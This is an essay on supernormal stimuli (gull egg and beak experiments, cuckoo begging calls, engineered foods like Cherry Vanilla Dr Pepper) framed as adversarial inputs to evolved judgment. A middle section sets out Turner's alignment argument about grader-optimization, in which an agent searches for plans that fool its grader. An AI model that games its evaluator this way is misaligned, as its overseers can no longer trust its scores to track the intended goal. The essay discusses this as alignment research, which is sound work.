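# Supernormal stimuli and engineered products as adversarial inputs to human judgment

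## Evolved evaluators, adversarial inputs and the grader-optimization argument

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, draws a stronger response from an animal or a person than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The idea comes from the study of animal behaviour, and writers have since applied it to junk food, pornography, slot machines and social media. Researchers in artificial intelligence know of a related problem, which is that someone who searches long enough can usually find an input that a scoring program rates very highly but its builders consider worthless.

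Suppose a woman with a free afternoon is choosing between a swim, a film and a visit to a friend. She imagines each one, notices how appealing it feels, and chooses the swim. Now suppose a snack company wants to sell her a cracker. Its staff make several hundred recipes with different amounts of salt, fat and crunch, test them on her, keep the ones she likes best and vary those again. Her feeling of "that's good" decides both choices, but she compared three options to find a good afternoon, whereas the company compared hundreds to produce the feeling, or at least the purchase that follows from it. If she is tired and her friend's flat seems further away than it is, she misses a slightly better afternoon. If some mixture of salt and fat tastes better to her than it is worth, a search through hundreds of recipes will probably find it, even if nobody at the company is looking for a flaw in her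 palate.

Her palate and her gut feeling about the swim are both evaluators. An evaluator is whatever in an animal, person or machine rates options and so steers choice. In a computer program, it may be a scoring function. The company is an outside optimizer, meaning a process other than the person choosing that selects inputs for their effect on that person's evaluator. Natural selection and training algorithms can also be outside optimizers, though neither has intentions. The woman does her own planning when she decides how to spend her afternoon, because she generates and compares options in pursuit of her own aims. Her search and the company's also differ in optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for high ratings. This pressure rises with the number of options tried and the quality of the feedback.

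The term "adversarial input" comes from machine learning. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the standard case, in which someone slightly darkens some pixels of a photograph and slightly lightens others. People do not notice the difference, but an image classifier reports complete confidence in a nonsensical label. More generally, an adversarial input is one that was selected or built because the evaluator rates it higher than it deserves by a stated standard. A supernormal stimulus need not meet that description. A pebble that happened to be bigger and more boldly speckled than any egg might be supernormal to a nesting bird, though nothing had selected it for its effect on birds. The comparison between a snack and a doctored photograph is also limited, because the photograph is almost identical to an ordinary one, while a snack can be very unlike any natural food. But both may have been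 selected for their effect on a particular evaluator.

### Why an evolved sense of taste can go wrong

No animal can observe how its behaviour will affect its number of descendants. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) point out in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that those effects may take many generations to appear. Every organism therefore has to rely on imperfect proxies. Sweetness is one such proxy because it went along with calories, which were scarce.

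The philosopher Nathan Cofnas gives a more exact account of what it means to rely on a cue. For an organism to track some condition E in its surroundings, writes Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, the presence of E must raise the probability of some internal state M, which the organism then uses as a sign of E. In symbols:

P(M | E) > P(M | not E)

An animal can meet this modest requirement and still do badly, because what matters to it in state M is the reverse probability, P(E | M), which also depends on how common E is. Suppose a taste fires for 90 per cent of nourishing things and 10 per cent of everything else. If half the candidate foods are nourishing, the taste is right nine times out of ten when it fires, but if only one in ten is nourishing, the same taste is right half the time.

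Cofnas borrows a clear example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the pull leads down, away from the oxygen-rich surface and towards the oxygen-poor water where they belong. If a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same cue leads it up towards the surface, even though nobody has designed anything to fool it.

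Food is a more complicated case. Cofnas distinguishes environments that cause an organism to misrepresent its surroundings from environments that it represents correctly but in which its usual response no longer benefits it. An artificial sweetener seems to belong to the first kind, because the tongue registers sugar when there is none. Chocolate seems to belong mostly to the second. The tongue correctly registers sugar and fat, but extra calories now harm many of the people who eat it, and a more accurate tongue would not help them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes a taste bud in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) as a molecular sensor wired to reinforcement circuitry. Ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and left descendants, but that history gave the sensor no way to detect whether eating sugar is still beneficial.

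Yudkowsky's best-known treatment of the subject, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), uses a candy bar as its main example. He argues that the bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved, so it matches the taste buds far better than any food they evolved with. He calls it "an impossibly distant outlier on the old ancestral graphs". Taste used to indicate healthy food, but it now responds most strongly to products like the candy bar.

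It is too strong to claim that ice cream has more concentrated sugar and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could eat. They had honey and animal fat, and fat with honey poured over it can contain more of both sugar and fat than ice cream does. Yudkowsky later used bear fat with honey and salt flakes to make a different point: an alien who knew only which nutrients humans evolved to crave would predict that dish and not ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes how a blogger served the dish to fellow writers in November 2025. About ten people came and six filled in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally; each food averaged 8.5 out of 10. Six volunteers comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream provide only weak evidence, but it is some evidence against the idea that concentration of sugar and fat is what sets the modern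 product apart. Ice cream is also far easier to mass-produce than bear fat, which makes it cheap and widely available, and manufacturers can keep adjusting a product they sell. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, which counts chocolate among the supernormal stimuli, notes that producers have fine-tuned their recipes for maximal effect.

Yudkowsky's account of how sellers adjust their products is the part of his essay that holds up best. He argues that a seller has an incentive to make a product "5% more tempting" than the leading competitor's, and that this incentive persists even after the product has outdone everything in the ancestral environment, and even after the customer starts to suffer. Sellers have no equally strong incentive to make food as healthy as it is tasty, because people cannot taste healthfulness. He considers one possible limit on how addictive online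 games become, which is that players who lose their jobs can no longer pay the subscription. But game makers compete with each other, and he supposes that a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers.

Those percentages are illustrations, and the essay gives no sales data to support them. It also gives little weight to buyers who anticipate the danger. One reader commented that they had never bought *World of Warcraft*, a game Yudkowsky mentions, because they expected to become addicted to it. If enough people did the same, the most compelling games would lose sales. The strength of the incentive probably varies a good deal between industries. The argument does establish that the search only requires companies to keep what sells, without anyone there knowing about evolution or wishing the customer ill.

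### Three standards of error

An evaluator can rate something too highly only relative to some standard, and people who write about superstimuli do not always state which standard they mean. Possible standards include evolutionary fitness, the person's welfare, and the person's own considered judgment. The same act can rate well by one of these and badly by another.

Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception and are happy with their two children can satisfy that desire without having more. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this "adaptive lag" among the hypotheses about why birth rates fell. Under this hypothesis, contraception separates sex from reproduction, and natural selection has not shaped human psychology to choose the best family size. Evolutionary researchers still disagree about the causes of low fertility, but there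 is decent evidence about its effects. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that having few children improved descendants' social and economic position for up to four generations but reduced the total number of long-term descendants. *When parental care hurts*, a 2025 review, also describes today's exceptionally low fertility as no longer maximizing fitness.

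The couple are making a mistake by the standard of fitness. They are probably not making one by the standard of welfare, since they have the family they can afford and enjoy, and certainly not by their own judgment, since they thought about it and this is what they wanted. This disagreement is unsurprising because evolutionary theory, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain, predicts that individuals will readily give up their own well-being when further reproduction increases fitness. Fitness is a poor guide to whether someone has chosen badly, because by that standard, misery is the better choice whenever it yields more descendants. It remains useful for explaining where an evaluator came from and why it fails where it does.

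Welfare and considered judgment can also conflict. Someone with mild diabetes who orders chocolate cake on a birthday, knowing what it will do, would defend the decision the next morning, though a doctor might call it an error by the standard of welfare. Someone else, who is perfectly healthy and no less happy for the cake, regrets every dessert out of a conviction that pleasure is shameful, even though eating it was no error by that standard. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* separates the cause of a taste for chocolate from its consequences, and both from what eating chocolate means, which it leaves to the eater's own moral philosophy. Yudkowsky himself thinks chocolate tastes good, wishes it did less harm, and would be content to redesign either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

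Other cases seem bad by all the standards. Yudkowsky opens his essay on superstimuli with people who died after playing online games for days without rest.

Considered judgment is a difficult standard to apply because an outside optimizer may be able to influence it. A gambler mid-session may sincerely say that he wants to carry on. If that settled the matter, no product that held his attention could ever count as exploiting him. "Considered" therefore has to mean something like what he would say away from the machine, with the odds in front of him and some memory of last month's gambling. Every version of the standard leaves room for dispute.

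A strong response to an exaggerated cue is not by itself a mistake. Cofnas lists dolls and teddy bears among the objects that exaggerate natural cues, and a child who loves a teddy bear is not making a mistake in any sense that matters. He also discusses the suburban lawn. People seem to have evolved a liking for open green land with scattered trees, like the safer parts of the African savannah, and a lawn is greener and more even than any savannah was. The pleasure is real, but lawns can also do harm. A popular lawn herbicide is associated with reduced sperm quality in men and a higher risk of miscarriage in pregnant women. Anyone who calls the lawn a mistake has to base that judgment on the herbicide rather than on the intensity of the pleasure.

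Some authors build harm into their terms. Lloyd and colleagues define evolutionary mismatch as a detrimental consequence of placing an evolved trait in a new environment. Cofnas objects that this definition makes it impossible to ask whether a given departure from ancestral conditions is good or bad. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats that go unused in a place without cats, but such a place is good for mice. His neutral usage also suits supernormal stimuli better. Whether a candy bar is supernormal depends on how people respond to it. To call it an adversarial input, we also need to know how it came to be selected and by what standard its rating is too high.

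### The evaluation-child and the value-child

The same vocabulary applies to a dispute about how to build AI systems. Some proposals divide a decision-making system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. If the designers want diamonds, they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce and an actor that searches for the highest-scoring plan. In a 2022 essay written with Garrett Baker, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that such designs are fundamentally flawed. The actor tries to maximize the grader's estimate of diamonds rather than the diamonds themselves, so it has an incentive to look for plans that the grader overrates.

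Turner explains this with a parable about a mother whose son fools about at school. She wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can install either of two motivations in him. The evaluation-child cares, above all, about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while the value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first nobody can tell the two boys apart, since both study and stay out of trouble. The evaluation-child has a model of his mother in his head that rates each plan by its predicted consequences, and he takes the plan with the highest rating. As he gets cleverer, he learns more about what affects the rating. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without her realizing it, this slightly raises the ratings of plans that involve time near the teacher. So he works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. Much later,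 when he is far more intelligent than any human, he studies his model of her as a programmer might study code. He finds that some absurd act, such as writing a certain string of scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle, makes the model return ten million where it used to return eight or nine. He now has no reason to do any homework. The more plans a search covers, the more its top rating tends to result from error, which is known as the optimizer's curse, and the evaluation-child is searching as widely as he can.

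The value-child also becomes far more intelligent than any human. When he foresees that a plan would involve slacking off, he drops it, because he does not want to slack off. The scribbles on the blackboard do not attract him. He may well make mistakes, and Turner grants that some could be fatal, such as overestimating how much amateur brain surgery would help his concentration, but he is not looking for plans that fool him.

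Turner calls the evaluation-child's kind of motivation grader-optimization. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from a grader. The grader can be a model or even a mathematical function, and the same problem arises even though the boy never tampers with his mother or anything else outside his head. The term describes an agent's motivation rather than its training. Developers who reward a system each time it touches a diamond are in a sense grading it, but the trained system may or may not end up wanting a high grade.

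Turner argues that a person can rate options and pick the best without being a grader-optimizer. In Turner's example, a man thinks of five things to do with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun. He uses the rating as a means to having fun. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his sole goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. A grader-optimizer would accept a plan that seemed wonderful during evaluation but would be no fun to carry out, whereas the man with the brother would turn it down if he knew what it was.

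People matter to Turner's case because they seem to show that an agent can act on its values without optimizing for its own evaluator's output. Human judgment is flawed, yet most people get through most days without searching for the thought or plan that would trigger it most strongly. They consider a few options, sometimes choose badly, and still care about their children and their work. If people can do this with tastes and intuitions that can be fooled, then perhaps an AI system could pursue diamonds without first acquiring a grader that no plan can fool.

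But the same people seem like a strange example. They eat snacks when they are no longer hungry, gamble on machines that return less than they take, and spend an hour longer on their phones than they meant to. They regret much of this, so at least some of it is error by their own considered judgment, and companies profit from it. All of these errors may come from outside optimizers whose searches differ from a person's own planning in ways that leave Turner's argument intact. But people may also do more of the searching themselves than Turner allows. Someone who drives across town for a particular ice cream, for example, is planning how to get a superstimulus. If much of the harm starts with such planning, human beings are much weaker evidence that an agent can be clever, have exploitable judgment and not exploit it.

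## Gull eggs, beak models and cuckoo chicks

In the experiments that made supernormal stimuli famous, biologists put a model egg or beak in front of a gull and watched how it responded. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who later won a Nobel Prize, and his students did much of this work. It grew out of the observation that animals respond to surprisingly little of what they can see.

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) calls the few features that trigger an animal's response "sign stimuli". The ornithologist David Lack found that an English robin defending its territory would attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. In Tinbergen's experiments, male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly and largely ignored a real dead stickleback with a normal belly. If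 an animal's response depends on two or three features, an experimenter who can vary them separately can produce combinations that the animal's ancestors never met.

### Eggs and beaks

When an egg ends up outside the nest, a gull will try to roll it back. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, used this habit to find out what a gull takes for an egg. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how, in the 1950s and 1960s, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns, made others that were square or gigantic, and took them with his students to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls ignored flat eggs and did not much like square ones, but they did all they could to retrieve a square egg if it was big and had rounded corners.

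The gulls' preference for larger eggs is not in dispute, but colour may also matter. According to the museum, the gulls cared little about speckles and not at all about colour. However, Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, cites later work by Baerends and his colleague Drent among studies that found supernormal responses to particular sizes and colours of egg. Ross-Smith also cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs hatch bigger and in better condition, so preferring large eggs makes sense for a gull's fitness unless the egg is a wooden model.

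The beak experiments are better known, though usually in simplified form. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half, and its chicks peck at the patch until the parent regurgitates food. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, credits Tinbergen with showing that the red dot is the critical component. Another researcher, Goethe, had already shown that the patch matters. He offered chicks two stuffed heads, one with its patch painted yellow, and two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen thought other colours should be tested too.

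He did so himself, with cardboard heads whose patches differed in colour and position. In the data he published in a Dutch magazine in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one. He later blamed this on his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for it. Tinbergen (1955), in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("Herring gull news"), cites the 1948 article for the finding that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach, and does not mention the result for black.

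The original data sheets and some of the models stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen moved to Oxford, and decades later the biologist Carel ten Cate ended up with them. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, suspects that they travelled in a chest of drawers from Tinbergen's old office. Ten Cate noticed that the sheets did not match the published accounts and began to mention this in lectures, and some of his students suggested running the experiment again.

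In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran Tinbergen's experiment twice with replicas of his models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, red again did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order as before. The chicks had lost the most interest in the model they saw most. So the preference for red held up, and Tinbergen had correctly guessed what was wrong with his data. However, he later described an experiment with equal presentations that he never carried out. In a separate essay, whose abstract Machteld reproduces, ten Cate traces how the story became "more and more detached from the original data" across Tinbergen's publications, and considers whether Tinbergen's expectations had influenced the retelling.

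### The red rod

A red patch on a yellow bill is what a parent has, so none of this concerned a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck described the supernormal beak in a 1950 paper. Their herring gull chicks responded most strongly to an object that hardly looked like a gull, a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith did in a closely related species, the lesser black-backed gull, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. The rods were painted knitting needles. In one experiment, Ross-Smith showed a rod and a flat card model of an adult's head to each of 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. On average, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds, about 27 per cent more than the 17.1 times they pecked the card head.

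To find out which features of the rod caused the chicks' response, Ross-Smith added them to the card head one at a time and showed the modified heads to 22 more chicks.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.41 | |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.50 | 0.09 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.05 | 0.64 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.94 | 3.53 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.09 | 6.68 |
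| Banded red rod | 20.91 | 10.50 |

The gains from the individual features add up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5. The chick seems to roughly sum the features it detects, without checking whether they belong together. The stripes contribute most, although no gull has white stripes on its bill.

The plain head received half as many pecks as the rod here, but in a third experiment it received 20.1 to the rod's 22.0, not a significant difference. Four of the other models in that experiment each had three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suspects that meeting so many attractive objects made the chicks peck more at everything. The size of the supernormal effect therefore depends a good deal on what else the chicks have just seen. The plain head was also a piece of card, so these tests don't show that a gull chick prefers the rod to its mother. In a separate experiment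 on chicks that had spent some time with their parents, heavier and presumably older chicks pecked less at flat models and more at real heads and solid ones.

Exaggeration also had a limit. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick drew the most pecks, 18.6, compared with 13.3 for a 1-millimetre rod and 15.7 for a 12-millimetre one.

### Why the response overshoots

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from underneath, where the bill looks narrow and the red patch looks long. Ross-Smith made a card model of the underside of a gull's head. It received 16.2 pecks, slightly fewer than the ordinary profile, which gave the idea little support. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red patch also show the supernormal response, which suggests that its cause is older than the patch.

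Ross-Smith leans towards the explanation that chicks prefer the rod because it resembles food. Parents often bring newly hatched chicks soft prey, and on Flat Holm this includes ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. In an earlier study by other researchers, chicks called to models of heads but were mostly silent with rods, even while pecking hard at them, as if they took the rods for food. If that is right, the rod is an exaggerated worm rather than an exaggerated parent, and it has been called supernormal by comparison with the wrong natural object. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

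A more general explanation for overshooting comes from experiments on learning. If an animal gets food for responding to one stimulus but not for responding to a similar one, it may respond most strongly to a stimulus it has never met, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how it can happen. A pigeon gets grain for pecking a disc 6 centimetres wide and nothing for pecking a disc 4 centimetres wide. Suppose that the grain builds up a tendency to peck, with a strength of 100 at 6 centimetres, which carries over to discs of similar size and fades as they become less similar. The lack of grain builds up a reluctance, with a strength of 60 at 4 centimetres, which spreads and fades in the same way. If both fade along a bell curve, the response to a disc of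 width *x* is:

response(*x*) = 100 × e^(−(*x* − 6)²/8) − 60 × e^(−(*x* − 4)²/8)

| Width of disc (cm) | Tendency to peck | Reluctance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 5 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 6 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 7 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 8 | 61 | 8 | 53 |

The pigeon responds most to the 7-centimetre disc, even though pecking it has never been rewarded. Moving from 6 to 7 centimetres reduces the tendency to peck by 12 points but reduces reluctance by 17. By 8 centimetres little reluctance remains, and the response drops below its level at 6. On this account the overshoot is modest and is always away from whatever the animal has learned to avoid.

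A chick fresh from an incubator has learned nothing about beaks, so peak shift in this strict sense cannot explain why it pecks at a rod. Some researchers still regard the two effects as essentially the same, and Ross-Smith suggests thinking of them as ends of a continuum, with more learning at one end and more inheritance at the other. Natural selection can do something similar to training. Suppose that real gull eggs are 6 to 8 centimetres long and that the egg-like things a gull should leave alone, such as pebbles, are all smaller. One gull has inherited a preference for whatever is closest to 7 centimetres, and another prefers the biggest rounded object. Both choose an egg over a pebble in any natural nest. They disagree only about objects bigger than any egg, and if neither ever meets one, the second gull leaves just as many descendants as the first, so selection cannot remove its preference.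 The biologists Arak and Enquist, on whom Ross-Smith draws, describe such preferences as hidden until somebody presents the right stimulus. On a beach covered with large round stones, the second gull would often choose a stone over an egg, and the preference would not last.

Some of these preferences are open-ended, meaning that they do not peak at an intermediate size. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, found such preferences in a tiny fish from Lake Tanganyika that lives and breeds in empty snail shells. They scanned a shell, printed replicas with one dimension stretched at a time, and gave each of 80 fish seven replicas and 20 hours to settle on one. The fish preferred shells that were bigger, longer or wider at the entrance. The longest replicas were 60.6 millimetres, three standard deviations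 above the average but barely longer than the longest of the 113 real shells they measured, at 60.0 millimetres. But length, width and entrance size vary together in real shells, so a fish in the lake would rarely meet a very long shell of otherwise ordinary proportions.

The fish's choice is hard to call a mistake, because a longer shell may let it retreat further from a predator. The researchers chose to vary length partly for that reason. A preference can be open-ended because more is better over the whole range that matters.

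Ross-Smith offers some reasons why gulls have not evolved white-striped bills, which might make their chicks beg harder. A chick that pecks furiously wastes energy, and it has to stop attending to the bill once there is food to swallow. The red patch also seems to signal the adult's condition, because its colour depends on pigments that birds can get only from their diet, and white stripes might not carry that information. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that natural differences in the patch's size strongly affected how intensely chicks begged. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the patch on one member of yellow-legged gull pairs, and the birds' partners doubled their feeding effort. A parent gull gains little from fooling its own chicks, because its reproductive success depends on their survival, but this reason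 does not apply to an unrelated bird in the nest.

### Experimenters, accidents and cuckoos

In the experiments above, Baerends and Ross-Smith deliberately varied eggs and rods and used the birds' behaviour as feedback, although they wanted to learn about gulls and had no use for the pecks themselves. Their searches covered only a couple of hundred eggs or seven thicknesses of knitting needle, which was enough because the birds' evaluators depend on so few features.

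Young gulls sometimes peck at red things that nobody chose as a stimulus. Goethe saw gull chicks peck at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes. After one of Tinbergen's radio talks, a ten-year-old named Catharine Lobb wrote to tell him about a tame young herring gull that her family had met on a seaside walk. It had pecked hard at a very red scab on her little sister's knee.

Cherries, shoes and scabs are red for reasons unrelated to gulls, so they are not adversarial inputs, and no one has shown that chicks prefer them to a bill. Accidental stimuli like these also do not change when animals learn to ignore them. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks adjust their pecking quickly with experience, and scabs will not become redder once a young gull has stopped pecking at them.

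Cuckoos are different because natural selection keeps adjusting them. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick gets rid of the other eggs or nestlings and grows up alone. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, explain why such a chick can beg so hard. Begging uses energy and may attract predators, whatever the species. An ordinary nestling that takes more than its share also harms its brothers and sisters, who share many of its genes, whereas a cuckoo has no relatives in the nest to harm. Cuckoos whose calls brought more food were more likely to survive and breed. Over many generations, this amounts to a search in which the foster parents' feeding supplies the feedback, much as sales do for a snack company.

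Tian and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which one cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulated reed warblers as strongly as those of a whole brood of their own. That is clearly supernormal for a single chick, but a cuckoo chick is so much bigger than a warbler chick that it needs about as much food as a whole brood. The warblers therefore seem to do a fairly normal amount of work in response to the calls, but they do it for the wrong chick, which in terms of fitness is about as bad a mistake as a parent can make.

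A cuckoo chick may also adjust its calls during its own lifetime. Earlier research that Tian and colleagues discuss found that nestlings develop different calls through experience with different hosts, and that this brings them more food.

### Cuckoo calls played to barn swallows

Tian and colleagues predicted that cuckoo calls would be a universal supernormal stimulus and would make even an uncommon host feed its young more often. If selection has instead fitted the call to particular hosts, it might work less well on others. They tested the prediction on barn swallows in a nature reserve in north-eastern China, where the cuckoo's main host is the Oriental reed warbler. One survey there found that cuckoos had parasitized 62 of 373 warbler nests. An earlier study found no parasitism in 349 swallow nests, though the researchers found one case a year among swallows in a nearby village from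 2021 to 2024.

The researchers fixed a small speaker within 30 centimetres of a swallow nest, filmed the parents for an hour at a time and counted feeding visits. The speaker was silent for one hour. In the other hours it played the begging calls of either swallow nestlings, recorded at ten nests, or cuckoo nestlings raised by reed warblers, also recorded at ten nests. In the last season, 2023, they added the calls of a cuckoo that swallows had raised. The experiment used 17 nests in the first season, 28 in the second and up to 48 in the third.

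Male swallows made fewer feeding visits during either kind of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only during the calls of cuckoos that warblers had raised. The researchers conclude that the call is adapted to the cuckoo's usual hosts and does not work on every bird.

The comparison with swallow calls is more convincing than the comparison with silence. The silent hour always came first, while the recordings were played in random order, so a swallow that grew tired of the speaker would look as if it were responding to the cuckoo. The recordings also differed in loudness. At 2.5 metres the swallow calls averaged about 66 decibels, the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos 62 and those of the swallow-raised cuckoo 59. A quieter call might attract less food, though it is harder to see why it should attract less than silence. A more worrying problem is that swallow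 calls, which should have increased feeding, had no consistent effect, so the setup may not be a very sensitive test of other calls. Females fed no differently from when the speaker was silent, and a difference among males in the pooled data was not significant when 2023 and the two earlier seasons were analysed separately.

The results for the swallow-raised cuckoo come from a single nestling. Such chicks are rare, and when the team found one in 2022 they recorded it for about 14 minutes on a mobile phone. They judged it to be around 20 days old, while the other cuckoos were 12 days old. Playing the recording at 45 nests gives a good idea of how swallows respond to it, but very little evidence of how swallow-raised cuckoos generally sound or whether they learn to adjust their calls to suit their foster parents.

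Other parasites have calls that work more widely. Tian and colleagues describe playback experiments with the shiny cowbird, a parasite whose chicks share the nest with the host's own. Its calls increased feeding by house wrens, which are hosts, and by great tits, which are not. Red-winged blackbirds in North America, where common cuckoos do not normally breed, brought more food to cuckoo calls than to those of the brown-headed cowbird, a parasite they do encounter. So a call can exploit a bird that had no part in shaping it, presumably when the bird's evaluator is similar enough to that of the host that did. The swallow result suggests that this carry-over can fail, and perhaps even backfire. Common cuckoos' calls evolved to work on reed warblers and a few other hosts, so whether they also work on a swallow is a matter of luck.

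Swallows may also have become harder to fool. Once a parasite turns up regularly, a preference that used to be harmless leaves its owner with fewer descendants, and selection can begin to act against it. The males' reduced feeding could be such a defence, and Tian and colleagues suggest that males may be better at recognizing the foreign calls. But few nests in the area are parasitized, so there can be little selection pressure on these swallows now, and the playback results could reflect either an evolved defence or unfamiliarity with the calls. Barn swallows' better-documented defences come earlier in the nesting season. The birds attack adult cuckoos, reject foreign eggs and nest close to people, all of which can prevent a cuckoo chick from begging in the nest.

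## Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed food

Natural selection took many generations to fit the cuckoo's call to its hosts. A food company can fit a product to its customers faster, because it can test a few dozen recipes on paid tasters and ask them what they think.

In 2004 Cadbury Schweppes wanted a new version of its soft drink Dr Pepper. Its last attempt, Red Fusion, had failed because customers hated it. In *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, the journalist Moss (2013) recounts how the company turned to Howard Moskowitz, a consultant with a doctorate in experimental psychology who had already "optimized" soups, pizzas and pickles for other manufacturers.

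### Finding the bliss point

In Retro Report's short film *Bliss Point*, Moskowitz describes how he began by giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking them to rate each one. People like a solution more as it gets sweeter, up to some middle level, and less after that. The level they like most is the bliss point.

The sweetest product is therefore not the one people like most, just as the thickest red rod was not the one gull chicks pecked most. This also suggests that a candy bar is not simply food with as much sugar as possible.

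A real product has several ingredients, and the best amount of one may depend on the others. Suppose tasters try drinks with whole-number amounts of cherry (*c*) and vanilla (*v*), and the following equation fits their average ratings out of 100. The numbers are invented.

liking = 61 + 2*c* + 14*v* − 4*c*² − 4*v*² + 4*cv*

The squared terms lower the rating when there is too much of either flavour. The last term means that the best amount of cherry rises with the amount of vanilla. Among the drinks people tasted, the best are one unit of cherry with two of vanilla and two of cherry with three of vanilla, which both score 79. The equation also covers the mixtures between these, and it peaks at 80 with 1.5 units of cherry and 2.5 of vanilla, a drink nobody has tasted. The predicted score changes little near the peak, so reducing the vanilla from 2.5 units to 2.3 lowers it by less than a fifth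 of a point.

For Dr Pepper, Moskowitz's firm prepared 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, with different amounts of cherry flavouring, vanilla flavouring and the sweet syrup that gives Dr Pepper its taste. It ran 3,904 tastings in four American cities, an average of 64 per formula. Tasters rested for five minutes between sips. They rated how much they liked each sample, how strong it tasted and how likely they were to buy it. Colour also mattered, because extra syrup darkened the drink and people liked it less.

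When Moskowitz plotted liking against the amount of syrup, he got an upside-down U with a broad top, so Cadbury could use 1.69 millilitres of syrup instead of 2 without making the drink less popular. The saving was tiny for each drink, but Moskowitz's colleague Michele Reisner told Moss it was worth millions. The drink went on sale as Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper and was very successful.

Sixty-one formulas is a small search by machine learning standards, though the fitted surface extends it to every mixture in between. The feedback was what people said after a sip, which is a good measure of how much they like the drink and a fair guide to whether they will buy it, but a poor guide to how much they will drink in a week or whether they will be glad of it later. Once the drink was close to the maximum for liking, the company looked for the cheapest recipe that would keep it there, which contained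 less of the sugary syrup.

People don't always eat the most of the foods they like best. Moskowitz noticed this in his first job, at a US Army laboratory that wanted soldiers to finish their rations. The soldiers liked strongly flavoured dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of them. White bread never excited them, but they could eat a lot of it. Tiring of a distinctive flavour is called sensory-specific satiety. Moss reports that it became a guiding principle for food companies, and attributes the success of Coca-Cola and Doritos to complex formulas with no single overriding flavour. If so, some companies have designed foods that people don't get tired of. But people would also keep buying such foods, so we can't tell from the principle alone whether a company wanted bigger portions or loyal customers.

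### Two categories that overlap

Scientists use "hyperpalatable" and "ultra-processed" to describe different properties of food. "Hyperpalatable" refers to what a food contains. The usual definition comes from Tera Fazzino and colleagues, and *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population*, a Brazilian study, restates it. A food qualifies if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

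| Combination | First condition | Second condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and salt | More than 25% of calories from fat | Sodium at least 0.30% of weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Starch and salt | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate other than sugar and fibre | Sodium at least 0.20% of weight | Bread, crackers, popcorn |

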